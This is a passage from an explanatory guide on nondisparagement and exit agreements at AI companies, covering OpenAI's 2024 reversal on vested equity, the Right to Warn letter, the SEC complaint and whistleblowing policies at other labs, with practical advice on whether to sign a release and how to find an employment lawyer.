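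Someone with no vested equity and no severance on offer may lose nothing by refusing to sign. Someone in Kokotajlo's position who refuses keeps their legal claims and takes on no new duty of silence, but has to be able to accept losing the equity or fighting a long lawsuit to recover it.

**Signing** is reasonable for a person who has no claims, does not expect to speak about the company, and would rather have the matter settled. They should treat the decision as final, because Nolo warns that overturning a signed release can be very difficult. Needing the money is unlikely to help them overturn it. The EEOC describes a woman who said she had no real choice but to sign because she was her family's source of income, and the court held that this was not duress.

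### Finding and paying a lawyer

The company's lawyers represent the company, so a departing employee needs a lawyer who mainly represents employees, is licensed in the state whose law governs the agreement, and understands equity in private companies. The California Employment Lawyers Association lists lawyers who act for workers. The State Bar of California certifies referral services and lets the public check a lawyer's licence and disciplinary record. The employee should ask whether the firm has worked for the AI company or its main investors. They should also contact the firm from a personal account and device, since an employer may be able to read anything on its own systems.

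Many lawyers will review an agreement for a flat fee. Employees may want to ask whether the fee covers the grant agreement as well as the release, because reading the two together is much more useful than reading the release alone. Tax questions may need a second adviser. Employees can also ask the company to help pay, provided they choose the lawyer themselves.

Free help is harder to find for a routine review. Legal aid organisations usually have income limits that AI researchers exceed. Nonprofits such as Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network support people who want to report wrongdoing, which includes some departing staff but not those who only want a contract checked. Lessig offered free representation after the Vox story, and Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name to others, so asking former colleagues may be the quickest way to learn who is helping now.

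### When a review may not be worth it

However, Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* says the average worker probably doesn't need a lawyer and may not be able to afford one after a layoff. Amy Spurling, who runs a company that sells employee-benefits software, says in the article that she has never seen a release without a nondisparagement clause. She advises people below management level to "just sign the paper and take the money" unless they see a red flag, such as a ban on working for competitors.

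She is often right about ordinary severance. Someone offered eight weeks' pay at $2,000 a week, with no equity and no complaint against the employer, would spend 15 per cent of the $16,000 on the $2,400 review, and the lawyer might change nothing. If they refused to sign, they would lose the severance. They may only need to read the agreement carefully and perhaps pay for a short consultation about anything unclear.

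But Spurling is describing agreements that come with new compensation, which she says companies have to offer to get them signed. OpenAI's standard release offered none. The fact that nondisparagement clauses are common doesn't mean companies commonly threaten vested equity over them, and a standard clause can still bind someone for life. Omar Ochoa, a plaintiffs' lawyer also quoted in the article, says people who sign should assume the employer is prepared to enforce the agreement.

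Many departing employees will find severance and vested equity in the same document. They can ask the company to confirm in writing that the equity is safe whether or not they sign. If it does, they only need to decide whether the severance is worth agreeing to stay silent. If it refuses, they have a much stronger reason to pay for a lawyer.

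## OpenAI's reversal, Lessig's representation and terms at AI labs since

In May 2024 OpenAI told former employees in writing that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed its exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). On 23 May it publicly promised to remove the nondisparagement clause from its exit papers and to release former employees from clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap had faced questions about the agreements at a staff meeting the day before.

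The reversal came six days after the first Vox report, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, reports that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of the article's publication.

After the reversal, OpenAI's standard exit papers no longer included the clause, but the company could still ask for silence in exits it negotiated individually. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher fired before the reversal, says OpenAI dismissed him just before his first vesting date and then offered him close to $1 million in equity if he signed its exit documents. He refused. Because the offer included new equity, a promise made in return would have been much harder to challenge.

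### What the release emails changed

For people who had already signed, a lot depended on which email OpenAI sent them. Some former employees compared theirs in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. William Saunders, a former research engineer, quoted one in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, quoted another that said "it is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". A non-solicitation provision is usually a promise not to recruit the company's staff or take its customers.

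A lawyer would much prefer Schlatter's wording, "is releasing you", because it ends the promise. "Does not intend to enforce" describes OpenAI's plans on the day it wrote, which can change. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) said the weaker wording would not give him as much comfort as he would like. Someone who relied on it and spoke out would have a decent defence if OpenAI sued, since it would look unfair for a company to punish people for believing its reassurance. But they would have to make that defence in arbitration, where the loser pays both sides' lawyers.

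The firmer email, however, freed Schlatter from only two kinds of promise. The rest of the agreement stayed in place, including the secrecy clause, so he asked OpenAI's personnel department for permission before mentioning his release. Saunders's email covered the whole agreement, and he assumed that this included the secrecy clause. Schlatter's email also did not restore the legal claims that people had waived, or mention the promise not to interfere with OpenAI's business relationships, although OpenAI may have meant to include that promise under "non-solicitation".

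OpenAI told Beth Barnes, who runs METR, that it would release her from the nondisparagement and non-solicitation provisions of the general release. For similar provisions in other documents she had signed, it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" them. She was the former employee who doubted the email's legal status because of the rule that both sides must sign any change.

That rule is probably less of an obstacle than it looks. Under section 1541 of the California Civil Code, someone who is owed an obligation can release it in writing without getting anything in return. To avoid being bound by its own email, OpenAI would have to argue that the release failed because OpenAI had not collected a signature, and an arbitrator might not be receptive to that argument. The case for a binding release is stronger for the words "is releasing you" than for a statement of intention.

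A one-paragraph amendment, signed by both parties, would settle the matter. It should name the nondisparagement, noninterference and secrecy promises and say that they have ended. Anyone who has only a 2024 email can still ask for an amendment, and a lawyer could draft it in under an hour.

Oddly, OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses kept the clause in force for employees who had enough bargaining power to get a promise from the company in return. Piper, commenting under the same post, said that they included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Hilton guessed that the exception covered only the original Anthropic group and perhaps a few other senior people. If so, it affected few people, but some of them run one of OpenAI's main competitors and often speak about AI policy.

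### How many people OpenAI released

A post from about 1 June 2024 estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. It counted only five who had publicly reported being free of the clause after signing, and inferred that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. AIWI repeats the figure of five from that post in a case study that covers events up to 2026. No newer count seems to exist.

Piper thought the inference was wrong. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the reversal all told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them, and she could see nothing they had in common that would have let the company pick them out. Many others later told her the same. She knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and did not receive an email, except people with mutual clauses. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably get one, but those she knew of got a release when they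 wrote to the personnel department.

Her evidence is better than the count, which measured only how many people chose to post about their contracts within days of the emails. Hilton, who had received a release himself, gave several reasons for keeping quiet: some legal ambiguity remained, some people were still deciding what to say, and most did not want to criticise their old employer or join a public controversy. One commenter still found it strange that people in AI policy and safety testing, whose work depends on public trust, had not cleared the matter up. That is a fair complaint, but Schlatter's case shows that even someone who wanted to clear it up might have thought he needed permission.

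### Selling the equity after the reversal

OpenAI's message promised not to cancel units, but OpenAI had threatened to keep the employee with a lawyer out of tender offers. In late May, a former employee wrote to ask the company whether it would exclude anyone from those sales "under any circumstances". He had received no answer by publication, according to a June CNBC story that thezvi quotes.

Some former staff also worried that OpenAI could take their units for nothing. Its documents let it buy out a departed employee's interest at any time for "fair market value", and staff had been reporting their units to the tax authorities as worth $0 when they received them. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0. The fear was probably exaggerated, because a unit's value on the day of the grant is a poor guide to its value years later, when investors are paying for it. But OpenAI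 could still force someone to sell at a price they disliked without breaking its promise not to cancel anything.

In June 2024 OpenAI changed its policy so that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) describes the next big sale, in December, when SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from about 400 current and former employees at $210 a share. Each could sell up to $10 million. If sellers offered more than SoftBank wanted, current staff had priority, and OpenAI guaranteed former staff only $2 million in sales each.

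This was not quite equal treatment. OpenAI put the eligible stock at $2 billion, so if everyone had tried to sell all of it, the whole $400 million shortfall would have fallen on former employees. The terms were still a clear improvement for former employees, who could now sell at least $2 million. In at least two earlier offers, that had been the most they could sell. Earlier rules had also penalised people who joined competitors. None of these changes stops OpenAI from setting different terms for a later sale.

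Hilton credited OpenAI with also withdrawing a threat in the agreements that staff signed on joining. Those agreements had said staff could lose vested equity if OpenAI fired them for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. An employee could therefore have lost equity without ever seeing the exit papers.

### Lessig and the Right to Warn letter

Lessig was known for founding Creative Commons, which promotes public access to copyrighted work, and for representing Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook. Kokotajlo said on a podcast that after the Vox story, Lessig offered him free help. Other former employees also became clients. Gazetteer SF reported that Lessig had 15 clients by mid-June 2024, five more than a week earlier.

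No account of OpenAI's decision to reverse course mentions Lessig, though people sometimes credit him with it. He may have been in touch with Kokotajlo before 23 May, but OpenAI had begun to retreat within hours of the first article, and Lessig's public role started in June. Three weeks after OpenAI's promises, Lessig, who was advising the largest known group of its former staff, did not regard their freedom to speak as secure. He told Gazetteer SF that his clients still worried about liability if they spoke, and that he was looking at "every legal option", including a lawsuit.

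Some of those clients helped write *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter of 4 June that asked all advanced AI companies to accept four principles. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

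The signatories wanted companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That phrase would cover excluding a critic from a tender offer as well as cancelling their units. The signatories also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They wanted companies to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets were protected.

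The last and most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Until an adequate anonymous process existed, employees would remain free to go straight to the public.

Lessig argued for these principles because whistleblowing law leaves a gap when a dangerous decision breaks no law. AIWI says he compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. He also discussed how far the right should extend in *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), a podcast episode from later that month.

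Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblowers needed protection but called the letter a serious error. He thought its fourth request would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into discussions about launches knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

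Achiam described the request as broader than it was, since the signatories accepted that people should use a proper internal process first. But no company had the full process they described, so the exception would have applied immediately. Mowshowitz supported the other three requests but thought this one went too far. The dispute doesn't weaken the case against nondisparagement clauses, which restrict even criticism that reveals no secrets. Achiam said a narrower request to allow discussion of risks without confidential material would have been enough.

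OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee, but did not accept or reject the four principles. The letter seems to have had more effect on legislators. According to AIWI, the expert report that California's governor commissioned before SB 53 refers to the signatories' requests.

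### The SEC complaint and the 2025 court filing

Stephen Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, filed the SEC complaint that followed, not Lessig. Kohn says in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that one or more whistleblowers approached the firm about OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements. After filing the complaint, the firm wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July 2024 to press for an immediate investigation. Senator Grassley's office gave the Associated Press a copy of the letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

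The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* reports that the complaint alleged OpenAI made staff give up whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before reporting to the authorities. Clause 5 of the release that Vox published supports the allegation about awards but not the one about permission. But the complaint also covered employment and nondisclosure agreements, which may have had different terms.

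OpenAI's public promises in May had not mentioned the waiver of awards. A person released from the nondisparagement clause could therefore still have had a contract that, on its face, waived an SEC award.

Five senators wrote to Altman that July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised employees for raising concerns. In August Grassley asked how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. AIWI says nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action. An SEC inquiry can end without an announcement, so the lack of disclosure does not show that the agency found the agreements lawful.

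In April 2025, Lessig asked the federal judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept a brief from 12 former employees. Musk was suing over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and the former employees thought OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission. The 12 included Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, who had all signed the Right to Warn letter.

Todor Markov, one of the 12, discussed the exit agreements in a three-page declaration. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his claim that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and his part in them. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he said that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.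 His declaration is one former employee's account and is weaker evidence than Altman's signatures on the company documents. Still, he made the accusation under his own name while holding equity that OpenAI could once have threatened to cancel.

### Terms at other labs

Anthropic also had nondisparagement clauses in its severance agreements. In July 2024, after a public discussion of those agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing such clauses since 1 June. He added that Anthropic would not enforce the existing ones and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, which avoided the problem that had kept Schlatter quiet. But "would not enforce" has the same weakness as OpenAI's wording, so someone who signed an older Anthropic agreement has equally good reason to ask for a signed release.

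AI companies have since published more about how staff can raise concerns. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI reviewed the policy and warns that its protection against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding. At the start of 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had described its own policy and committed to publishing it.

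The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether they say publicly that their secrecy and nondisparagement agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. In the January 2026 edition of its index, which AIWI cites, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.

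These scores reflect companies' public statements, so they are a poor guide to any one person's contract. A company can promise to protect whistleblowers who report a danger and still forbid former staff to criticise it in an article. Ten months after Google received a score of 7, the Washington Post reported on the DeepMind contracts in London that forbid such criticism.
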